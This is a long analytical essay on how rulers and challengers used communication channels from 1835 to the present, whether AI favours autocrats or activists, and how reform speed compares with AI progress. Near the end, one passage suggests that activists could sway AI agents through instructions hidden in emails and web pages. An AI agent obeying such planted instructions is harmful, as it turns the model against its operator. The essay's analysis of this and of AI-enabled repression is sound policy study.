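Rulers and challengers both saved years of trial and error by copying methods from abroad. Barricades remained a French technique for two centuries, then appeared in Brussels in 1787. In 1848 they spread to dozens of cities within months, often through students, exiles and travelling workers, according to Traugott. The organisers who brought down Serbia's president in 2000 later advised activists in Georgia and Ukraine. Governments also copied one another, and they could do so openly, through embassies and police training.

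An organisation also has to survive a defeat to learn from it. Many barricade commanders had fought in earlier revolts, so a government that imprisoned them removed much of what the insurgents knew. Louis-Napoléon began his coup in 1851 by arresting leading opponents, and those who resisted had little coordination. Armies lost much less of their knowledge when they failed. Louis-Philippe was overthrown in February 1848, but many of his officers were still serving when Paris rose again four months later.

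Low-risk experiments also helped people adapt, though the risk was rarely low for both sides. A printer who lost one shipment could send another by a different route, but a crowd that tried a new kind of barricade might lose its best people in an afternoon. In 1849 Marshal Bugeaud, who had seen soldiers mix with the crowd in Paris, ordered troops in Lyon to open fire if rioters came within 200 yards and refused to stop. Such orders kept people from testing and improving their appeals to the soldiers.

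Some movements never got a second attempt. In 2011 Bahrain's monarchy crushed protests with Saudi help, and Syria's president Bashar al-Assad used the army against peaceful crowds. Many Syrians took up arms, but Assad fell only in December 2024, to an armed offensive after a war that had killed hundreds of thousands. Cases like these bias estimates of how long challengers took to adapt. We can measure that time only for challengers who lasted long enough to adapt, so the typical challenger was slower than the record suggests.

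### Does AI help both sides learn equally?

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, that recorded protests in China have continued to rise as digital surveillance has grown. If AI gave rulers a decisive way to stop protest, the effect should appear first in China. People there still protest about unpaid wages, land seizures and demolished homes. Even a post that censors delete can alert others that something has happened.

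This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A count of protests can rise just because monitors get better at finding them, and the Communist Party may tolerate a crowd demanding wages from a builder while it stops any national organisation from forming. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent. The protests against covid restrictions in November 2022 suggest how short the lag has become. Police filled the main sites within about two days and reportedly used phone data to trace people who had been there. The government soon dropped most of the restrictions, but the protesters did not build a lasting movement.

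Carrozza and colleagues are more worried about governments that are only partly authoritarian. China took decades to build its surveillance system, but other governments can now buy important parts of it ready-made. They name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested countries. These buyers can adapt faster because others have already made the mistakes. But Chinese surveillance also relies on neighbourhood committees and local police, so a government that buys the technology may not have enough people to act on what the cameras record.

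Challengers can also copy earlier tactics. A new organiser could ask an AI model how past strikes or smuggling networks worked, instead of having to find a veteran who had stayed out of prison. If the organiser used an open-weight model on a private computer, no company would have a record of the question. Knowledge of tactics might then survive after the group that used them was destroyed.

Trial and error is much easier for governments than for protesters. A government can adjust its censorship software every day, see which posts still get through and send the improved version to every province. If a change fails, the government can reverse it the next morning. Protesters also learn by trying things, but each attempt puts people at risk of arrest, and cameras record it for the police to study. AI therefore probably speeds up the ruler's learning more than the protesters', at least where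 the ruler controls the networks and keeps the data.

AI could also worsen the weakness that Chenoweth found in recent movements. Software can write slogans, translate them and tell thousands of people where to meet, so organisers might fill a square before they had built a strike fund, agreed on demands or learned whom to trust. A government could then wait for the crowd to go home, as many did in the 2010s.

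## How challengers used rulers' own communications before the internet

Besides smuggling books and running secret presses, a ruler's opponents could reach people through the ruler's own communication networks. Governments ran postal services, licensed radio stations and laid telephone lines to administer their territory, help merchants trade and spread their own messages. A ruler who closed one of these channels to stop his opponents also cut off his own officials and businesses. He could still try to remove the opponents' messages or punish the people who passed them on, but how well that worked varied greatly.

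### Abolitionist pamphlets in the American mail

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society in New York mailed pamphlets and newspapers to prominent white southerners. Steam presses had made printing cheap, and the federal post office carried newspapers to every town at low rates. On the night of 29 July, men used a crowbar to force open a window of the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, and took the sacks of abolitionist tracts. The historian Richard John describes the raid in BackStory's *How Much Is Too Much*. The next evening about 2,000 people, a seventh of the city's white population, watched the tracts burn along with effigies of three abolitionists.

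Charleston's post office had to stay open because merchants needed their mail. The postmaster, Alfred Huger, had guards escort the mail from the steamboat to his office, where he removed the abolitionist papers and kept them, according to the Zinn Education Project. BuzzFeed News' *The Post Office Has Always Been Political* recounts that New York's postmaster refused to send any more of the papers and claimed that South Carolina's laws bound him too. Amos Kendall, who ran the national post office, declined to overrule either man. Time quotes his explanation that officials had an obligation to the laws but "a higher one to the communities in which we live".

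No law covered the pamphlets, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington point out in *The Post-Office Controversy*, so Kendall and President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for a ban. Congress refused, and in 1836 made it an offence for postmasters to withhold mail unlawfully. Southern postmasters continued to do so. According to Ashton's *Ablaze* (2022), a crowd in Pendleton, South Carolina, burned leaflets and letters on the village green in 1849, and the authorities arrested a young man named John Barrett for distributing such material.

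The South depended on the mail, but it could still block the abolitionists' papers because they were easy to recognise and remove. The abolitionists had also written to people with little reason to help them, many of whom owned slaves. Enslaved people could have done slaveholders serious harm by refusing to work, but most could not read. The campaign had more effect in the North, where the raid led people who had cared little about slavery to object to censorship of the mail. The society grew from roughly 200 local branches in 1835 to more than 500 a year later, although it had been growing quickly before the raid.

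### Radio in the Algerian war

In French-ruled Algeria, the state controlled Radio-Alger, which served mainly European settlers. *Aqui a voz da Argélia* (Fanon, 1959), a Portuguese translation of an essay by Frantz Fanon, describes how the war for independence changed the use of radio. Fanon was a psychiatrist from Martinique who had joined the National Liberation Front (FLN). According to him, few Algerians had wanted a radio that brought the colonisers' voice into their homes. When the FLN began broadcasting in late 1956, shops sold out of radios within weeks. The French jammed the station and restricted sales of radios and batteries. Groups of listeners then relied on one person who held his ear to the radio, repeated what he had caught through the noise and invented some of the rest.

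Historians accept part of this account. Fanon's claim that owning a radio meant entering the war is probably too emphatic, according to Brazzoduro's *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*. But radios did become common. A French military source estimated that more than a third of the population had one in 1961, and many other people listened in groups. Algerians had also listened to hostile stations long before the FLN existed. *Subversive Sound* (Scales, 2010) describes how, in November 1934, the governor general asked the Algiers police to investigate rumours that café customers were listening to Arabic broadcasts from Italy that attacked French policy.

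The FLN's supporters could also broadcast from neighbouring countries, where the French police could not arrest them. Radio-Rabat in Morocco began an Arabic programme for the Algerian fighters in March 1956, and one fighter wrote in his diary that every broadcast gave his unit new energy. Radio helped morale, but by the time Algeria gained independence in 1962, after nearly eight years of war, much of the French public wanted France to leave Algeria, so it is hard to say that the outcome would have been different without the broadcasts.

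Radio had a clearer effect on French conscripts. In April 1961 a group of retired generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating with the FLN. They appealed to the conscripts by radio and promised them a shorter term of service. On 23 April de Gaulle broadcast a speech forbidding every soldier to obey the rebels, and Radio Monte-Carlo, which reached Algeria, repeated it every hour. The conscripts heard it on battery-powered transistor sets, which the army's own newspaper had promoted to them. Many of them obstructed officers who were tempted to join the coup, and it collapsed within days.

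The French information minister called this a "victory of transistors". Brazzoduro finds that excessive, and many senior officers had refused to join the generals or waited to see who would win. But the speech reached the conscripts, whom the generals needed most. Each conscript could also tell that the others had heard the same order, which made it safer for him to refuse to follow the generals.

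### Telephones and cassettes in Iran

The shah of Iran controlled radio and television and censored the newspapers. He had also spent oil money on a modern telephone network, and Iranians had bought cassette players to listen to music. Ayatollah Khomeini, in exile since 1964, used both. His aides read his statements over the telephone to supporters in Iran, who recorded them, copied the tapes and passed them on through mosques and bazaars. Others typed and photocopied the statements.

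The government had no good way to stop this. Cutting the international lines would have hurt banks, the oil industry and the army's dealings with its American suppliers, and a tape of a sermon looked like a tape of songs. Under pressure from the shah, Iraq made Khomeini leave in October 1978, but from a village near Paris he had better telephone connections and could speak to foreign journalists every day.

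*Small media, big revolution* (Sreberny and Mohammadi, 1994) traces how the cassettes and leaflets spread the revolution. Sreberny and Mohammadi both took part in it, so they saw these methods at first hand, but they could not observe how the revolution would have gone without the tapes and leaflets. They stress that the tapes carried a senior cleric's voice through mosques where people already knew and trusted each other. Tapes of a stranger might have had much less effect.

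In 1978, Iranians learned from cassette tapes what to demand and when to march, but the shah's position became hopeless because oil workers stopped production and soldiers deserted. In 2009, Iranians protesting against a disputed election had mobile phones and websites, which spread news far faster than cassettes. Oil production continued, the Revolutionary Guards stayed loyal, and the government survived. Tehran Bureau finds "a profound sense of déjà vu, if not actual progress" in comparing the 1978 cassettes with later blogs and social media.

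### Typewriters and photocopiers under communist rule

Communist governments could not run their offices without typewriters and copiers, so they tried to control who used them. From 1983, Romanians had to register their typewriters with the police and supply a sample of the type, so the police could match a leaflet to a machine. Soviet offices kept photocopiers in locked rooms and recorded who used them.

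Soviet dissidents typed banned texts through carbon paper, which gave about four readable copies at a time, and some readers then typed more. Whether a text went on spreading depended on the number of copies from each session (*c*), the share of readers willing to make more (*s*) and the share of those whom the police stopped first (*q*). On average, each session led to this many others:

further sessions = *c* × *s* × (1 − *q*)

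A text spreads if each copy leads to more than one new copy on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. If a typist makes four copies and half the readers are willing to retype it, the police have to stop at least half of those willing readers. If a photocopier makes 100 copies, they have to stop at least 98%. Photocopying therefore makes it much harder to suppress a text by tracing the people who copy it. But the police also made fewer readers willing to copy, because a few well-publicised arrests frightened many who were never in danger of being caught.

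The best-known Soviet underground bulletin, *A Chronicle of Current Events*, reported arrests and trials from 1968 until the early 1980s. The KGB arrested several editors and halted the bulletin for about eighteen months from late 1972 by threatening to make new arrests for each issue. The *Chronicle* later resumed, and foreign radio stations broadcast its reports back into the Soviet Union. But most of its readers were educated people in large cities, and they had no organisation that could shut down the economy.

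In Poland, the government's opponents did have such an organisation, the independent trade union Solidarity, which had almost ten million members when General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law on 13 December 1981. He interned thousands of activists and cut off telephones throughout the country, while the army and police used their own lines. Without telephones, the union could not coordinate a general strike, and troops broke the strikes that did begin, one workplace at a time. Over the following weeks, the government reconnected the telephones, with a recorded warning that it was monitoring calls. A ruler can evidently close a channel he needs if he has a substitute and the crisis is short.

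Solidarity activists then turned to print, producing tens of thousands of copies of a weekly paper, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, partly on smuggled equipment. Some workers at state publishing houses also printed underground papers on the government's own machines. Underground printing helped the union survive until 1988, though it did not end martial law. That year, new strikes and a failing economy pushed the government into negotiations. By then, the Polish leadership also had less reason to expect Soviet military help.

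### Fax machines in Beijing and Moscow

After the Chinese army fired on protesters in June 1989, Chinese students abroad faxed foreign news reports to hotels, companies and universities in China. Foreign trade depended on fax machines, so the government left most of them connected, but it placed guards beside some to collect the pages. The government also used foreign news to find its critics. After Xiao Bin told the American network ABC that the army had killed thousands of people, Chinese state television broadcast the footage and asked viewers to identify him. Two did, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

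The faxes came too late to affect the soldiers. Commanders had reportedly kept some units away from newspapers and television before sending them into Beijing, so those soldiers knew little about the protests beyond what their officers told them.

The timing was better in Moscow in August 1991, when messages from opponents of the Soviet coup reached some officers who were still deciding whose orders to follow. The coup's leaders banned most independent newspapers and took control of state television, but they left many telephone lines working, including those to Boris Yeltsin's headquarters. They may have needed the lines for their own officials or just been disorganised. Yeltsin's staff faxed his call for resistance to regional leaders and foreign newsrooms, and supporters handed copies to tank crews. That evening, staff at the state television news broadcast footage of Yeltsin on a tank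 despite the coup.

### Four conditions for success

Four conditions seem to have helped challengers in these cases: copying was cheap, the people who passed messages on were hard to trace, the ruler needed the channel, and the messages reached people whose actions mattered.

| Case | Cheap copying | Difficult tracing | Channel the ruler needed | Audience whose action mattered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
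| Mail to the American South, 1835 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Postmasters removed the pamphlets |
| Conscripts' radios in Algeria, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The coup failed |
| Telephones and cassettes in Iran, 1977–79 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The monarchy fell |
| Soviet underground typing | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly no | The state contained it |
| Polish underground press, 1982–89 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Solidarity survived to negotiate |
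| Faxes to China, June 1989 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, too late | The government survived |
| Faxes from Moscow, August 1991 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The coup failed |

Challengers did not always need secrecy. Yeltsin signed his appeals, and the confrontation lasted only three days, so nobody had time to trace and arrest everyone who copied them. The Polish printers, however, had to stay hidden for years. A ruler's need for a channel was also not enough to keep it open to challengers, since Huger could sort the mail and Jaruzelski could do without civilian telephones for a few weeks.

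Success depended on who the audience was. Every success in the table involved people who could stop something the ruler needed, such as oil production or an army's advance. This reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to decide that an audience mattered once the ruler has fallen. To avoid that, we have to ask beforehand what the ruler would lose if these people stopped cooperating. The table also contains only seven cases, which cannot be used to test conditions that were drawn from them.

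Research on East Germany supports the view that information alone does little. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden were out of range. Using this difference and surveys from 1988 and 1989, the political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that access to western television had made people somewhat more satisfied with the communist government. They suggest that viewers watched it mainly for entertainment.

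### Hosted and privately run AI

AI can write, translate and adapt messages to each reader with little effort, so it easily meets the condition about copying. But the messages still have to travel by phone, app or paper, so an activist's safety depends on both the model and the delivery channel.

A hosted AI model is more like a telephone exchange whose operator can listen to every call than like a cassette player, because a company runs the software and can record every conversation alongside the user's account and payment details. China requires AI companies to act against users who break the law with their services and to report them. An activist in China might be safer using an American model, whose records Beijing cannot simply demand, but the company could close the account. The US government could also order the company to withdraw the service, as happened with two Anthropic models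 in June 2026.

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company keeps records of what they do with it or can withdraw the service, but police who seize the computer may still find everything on it. A model small enough to run on a phone will be less capable, but it can still write leaflets or summarise a law.

AI also weakens the protection challengers get from a ruler's need to keep a channel open. Huger could sort newspapers by hand only because there were few of them and they were easy to recognise. If a small model can read 750,000 words for ten cents, reading a billion 75-word messages a day would cost about $10,000 a day. A government could keep the network running for business use and remove the messages it disliked, although it would also remove many harmless ones. Encryption can stop the government from reading messages in transit, which gives it a reason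 to block encrypted apps.

Exile may offer less protection too. Khomeini, the FLN's broadcasters and the Chinese students all spoke from places where their opponents could not easily reach them. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) urges leading AI companies to curb repressive governments' use of American technology against people abroad. Monitoring users would help companies do this, but the resulting records could endanger dissidents who use their models.

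### What activists have done with AI so far

Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi (2026) introduce ten essays in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September. They argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, and that falling costs have put it within reach of poorer governments. The average digital repression score on the index they use rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They consider AI a big factor in the rise, but the index also covers internet shutdowns and censorship, which governments can carry out without AI.

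Feldstein and Joshi also argue that the same tools help people organise and hold governments to account. They point to Hungary, where exposing corruption and opening channels outside the state-controlled media helped unseat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media forced leaders from office. These cases are evidence about phones, journalism and social media, but none shows that activists' use of AI changed the outcome.

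Nepal shows that rulers can still misjudge the effect of blocking a channel people need. In September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, partly because they had not registered with it. Large protests followed, and police killed at least 19 people on the first day. The prime minister resigned the next day, although the government had already lifted the ban. In Bangladesh in 2024, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina shut down the internet for several days and had police fire on crowds. She fled on 5 August, after the army became unwilling to shoot civilians to enforce her curfew. The protesters' phones mattered partly because they let soldiers see what was happening.

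More direct evidence about activists' use of AI comes from smaller projects. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists had two AI-generated presenters, La Chama and El Pana, read their reports so that no reporter had to appear on camera. In Belarus, the opposition put forward a chatbot, Yas Gaspadar, as a candidate whom nobody could arrest. Malý and Staunæs argue in *Synthetic dissidents* that such characters make it slower and harder to identify the people responsible. They acknowledge that these characters protect speech more than they help people coordinate, and that governments can create fake opponents of their own.

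In *New tech, new rules*, Brett Davidson (2026) describes ten case studies of how civil society organisations have responded to AI and social media. Fogo Cruzado, a Brazilian group, is using AI to test messages meant to reduce public support for police violence in poor neighbourhoods. Activists in Hong Kong have responded to AI surveillance with humour, innocent-sounding words and temporary organisations. These methods make people harder to trace, but short-lived organisations will struggle to build the trust and strike funds that Solidarity had.

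*How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, by Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation in the Journal of Democracy, is the most optimistic account. His organisation teaches activists to use OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model carry out tasks for them. He writes that they can now create complex programs for ten or a hundred dollars instead of tens of thousands, and that by May 2026 a chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone. But OpenClaw lets users choose the model, and activists who choose a hosted one still send their instructions to a company. Gladstein is also promoting tools his organisation helps to develop, and lower costs are not evidence that any campaign has succeeded.

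Even a movement with private models and untraceable messages would need to reach people who could refuse orders, and if AI did most of the work, only the few who maintained or supervised the machines could do so. Challengers might try to influence the machines directly, since AI agents sometimes follow instructions hidden in the emails and web pages they read. But once the operator discovers such a trick, an update can protect every copy of the software. The shah had no similar way to undo the effect of what his soldiers had heard.

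## The pace of political reform and the pace of AI

A strike or mutiny can win a concession within days, but the laws and institutions that make it last have usually taken much longer to create. A premise of the argument about AI is that machines could replace people before institutions adapt. Britain's industrial revolution is the usual example of slow adaptation.

### How long British workers waited

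Allen (2009) finds in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named this lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the lag was ending. The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

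In Allen's explanation, the new machines increased the demand for capital. The rate of profit roughly doubled, and owners invested much of what they earned. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise in line with productivity. Most workers still could not vote then, so political reform cannot explain much of the recovery in wages. The recovery depended on employers wanting more workers as they bought more machines.

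Other economic historians dispute this account. Gregory Clark thinks wages rose faster than output, which would make workers the winners, but Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that what workers could buy grew more slowly than what they produced, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. This is because wages kept up with productivity when he adjusted them for the prices of the goods workers made instead of the goods they bought. Allen's own figures in current prices show labour's share falling only from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. If Crafts is right, Engels' pause is a weak precedent for machines transferring income from workers to owners.

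Legal protection came slowly too. Parliament passed its first factory act in 1802, 31 years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill, and hardly anyone enforced it. An act of 1833 limited children's hours in textile mills and provided four inspectors for about 3,000 mills. In 1847, Parliament limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Parliament banned unions in 1799 and lifted the ban in 1824, but in 1834 a court still sentenced six Dorset farm labourers to be transported to Australia for swearing a secret union oath. Unions gained secure legal status in 1871 and the right to picket peacefully in 1875, soon after many of their members gained the vote.

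| Reform act | Main groups that gained the vote | Share of all adults who could then vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class men | Under 10% |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | About 16% |
| 1884 | Many working men in the countryside | Over 25% |
| 1918 | Nearly all other men, and most women over 30 | About 75% |
| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | Nearly all |

The early percentages, from The Politics Teacher's *The history of voting rights*, are approximate. The Open University's *Parliamentary reform* puts the electorate of England and Wales after 1832 at about 650,000, or 18% of men. In *How many people could vote in the UK*, Spychal (2026) estimates that at most 16.6% of men across the United Kingdom could vote in 1847, and probably nearer 15%, because some men were on several registers. In Ireland the figure was at most 7.5%.

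### Why reform took generations

In 1838 the Chartists, a mass movement of working people, demanded votes for all men and five other reforms. Parliament rejected their petitions, which had millions of signatures, but later granted most of the demands one at a time. According to UK Parliament, it dropped the property test for MPs in 1858, introduced the secret ballot in 1872, began paying MPs in 1911 and gave all men over 21 the vote in 1918, seventy-nine years after the first petition.

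Parliament could ignore a petition with little risk. Workers needed organisations that could survive a defeat, and these took decades to build. The engineers' union founded in 1851, for example, had paid officials and a large fund from weekly subscriptions, which few earlier unions had managed.

Their opponents also had to learn from experience. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that cotton mills earned their whole profit in the last hour of the working day, so a shorter day would ruin them. The mills stayed profitable after the ten-hour act. In 1860 Sir James Graham, who had resisted the limit as home secretary, told parliament that many of the predictions against it had been wrong. Opponents could not have learned this lesson much faster, because the mills first had to run under the new rule for several years.

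Some politicians never changed their minds, and reformers had to wait for them to retire or die. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, opposed extending the vote further until he died in October 1865. His successors introduced a reform bill the following March. It failed, and that summer a reform meeting in Hyde Park ended in clashes with the police. A Conservative government passed a broader act in 1867.

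Most of the acts also followed a crisis. Riots broke out in several cities while the House of Lords was blocking reform in 1831, and the Lords gave way only after the king agreed to create enough new members to outvote them. Before the First World War, about 40% of men could not vote, according to UK Parliament's *Influence and indifference*. Britain began conscripting men in 1916 whether or not they could vote, and extended the vote to them two years later.

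### Reforms that took months

Reform has sometimes been much faster. The American stock market crashed in October 1929, and unemployment reached about a quarter of the workforce in 1933, the year Franklin Roosevelt became president. By August 1935 Congress had protected the right to form unions and created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. It added a national minimum wage in 1938.

But the New Deal drew on decades of earlier work. Germany had introduced social insurance in the 1880s, and Wisconsin passed an unemployment insurance law in 1932. Roosevelt's labour secretary, Frances Perkins, had worked on factory safety since a fire killed 146 New York garment workers in 1911. The new laws left out farm and domestic workers, whom southern members of Congress had little interest in protecting.

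The British government acted faster still during the covid pandemic. It announced on 20 March 2020 that it would pay most of the wages of employees who had no work, and by May the scheme covered almost nine million jobs. Officials could do this because employers already reported every worker's pay to the tax authority. The scheme closed after eighteen months, so it gave workers no lasting power.

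Governments can also destroy protections quickly. On 23 March 1933, Germany's parliament gave Adolf Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's approval, less than eight weeks after he became chancellor.

Reform therefore need not take generations when a crisis affects millions of people at once and a plan and the offices to carry it out already exist. A sudden wave of layoffs caused by AI might create such a crisis. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might not, because no month would look much worse than the one before.

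### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of AI's progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. To estimate it, METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. A simplified version of the curve is

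chance of success = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the time horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on an older set of tasks. If the trend lasted through a four-year presidential term, horizons would grow about 2,300-fold at the faster rate and about 460-fold at the slower one.

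Time horizons have become hard to measure. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a model completes nearly every task, the length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest tasks in the set, and researchers have to guess how its success rate falls on longer ones.

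Even for shorter tasks, the estimates depend on how long people took to complete them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in those times could plausibly change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. But doublings may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute tasks were almost as difficult for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

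In November METR tried to measure a wider range of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on tasks relevant to AI research, some much longer than before and some requiring judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new tests for AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and few tasks in politics and management are of this kind.

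### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR also sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed, with great uncertainty, roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, not as a replacement.

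Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending may explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not.

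METR's findings led Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, to expect AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). They also made him less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for their experiments.

### From test results to everyday work

A model's capability is what it can do in a test. Adoption is how far people use it and reorganise their work around it. The political effect depends instead on whether a ruler or employer could now manage without the people who might refuse to cooperate.

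AI companies probably adopt AI faster than anyone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures look less impressive if the user needs reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long. METR had warned that its tasks are tidier than real work and that people who know a project finish such tasks faster than its testers did. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's data for tasks that were ambiguous or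 impossible, but even a sizeable error would not eliminate a gap this large.

Most American firms do not yet use AI, and adopting a new technology can be slow. Factories, for example, took about four decades to make good use of electric motors. But adoption rates don't show how much leverage people have lost, because a government could replace a few hundred surveillance analysts with AI without any visible change in national statistics.

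### Laws in force by December 2026

By one comparison, legislators have responded to AI much faster than they responded to cotton mills. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a California law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and legislators passed this one a year later. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

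Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. But the states mostly require developers to disclose information. None of the three state laws above would prevent a president from automating the federal civil service.

Some governments have delayed or weakened their AI rules. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for high-risk systems, including many that police forces and employers use, were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as machinery, to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The act also exempts all military and national security uses. In the United States, Colorado replaced its 2024 law in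 May 2026 with a version that dropped many of the testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress had not passed a general law on advanced AI by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and President Trump then tried to discourage such laws through an executive order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill in June that would have overridden some state rules for three years. A Republican legislator from Utah objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In November one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but she had not published the full text.

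The congressional elections of November 2026 may speed up reform. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a presidential veto if every member voted.

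The White House responded with an accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), access for outside evaluators still depends on each company's policy. By contrast, factory inspectors in 1833 had a legal right to enter mills.

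### Decades of adoption, or a century in a decade

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society. People have to learn new habits, organisations have to change their procedures, and hospitals or banks cannot take risks that a chatbot's users would accept. In their view, the later stages would take nearly as long even if AI test scores doubled faster, so institutions would have time to adapt.

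In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can do research, total research effort could grow far faster than the number of human scientists ever has, and produce a century of technological progress within a decade. At that rate, the 35 years between Britain's first and second reform acts would correspond to three and a half years, less than one full term of parliament. People would still deliberate and vote at human speed.

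So far, the evidence from companies supports Narayanan and Kapoor on everyday work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends on AI that can do most research without people, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had that in late 2026. But if METR is right about the acceleration at Anthropic, the first stage is already moving faster than when both papers came out.

Slow adoption of AI across an economy would also be less reassuring about political power than about jobs, because a ruler may need to automate only his guards, police and tax office. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the most caution in such high-stakes work. That is plausible for a government that answers to courts and voters, but less so for a dictator who fears a coup.

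### Could AI speed up reform as well?

AI could help legislators draft bills, compare foreign laws and summarise thousands of public comments. It could also help when inspectors have too much to examine, as the four responsible for 3,000 mills did, because software might read the records of that many companies. But METR's researchers saw the important evidence at Anthropic and then could not publish it, which suggests that reading is only part of the problem.

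The slowest parts of reform have been organising supporters, bargaining with opponents and waiting for elections. Suppose a reform takes ten years, of which drafting and gathering evidence take two. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the reform still takes 8.2 years.

AI could save much more time for a ruler who does not have to bargain over laws. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write and revise its laws, and expected this to make the process 70% faster. AI might therefore speed up decrees more than democratic legislation, which would widen the gap between rulers and those trying to restrain them.

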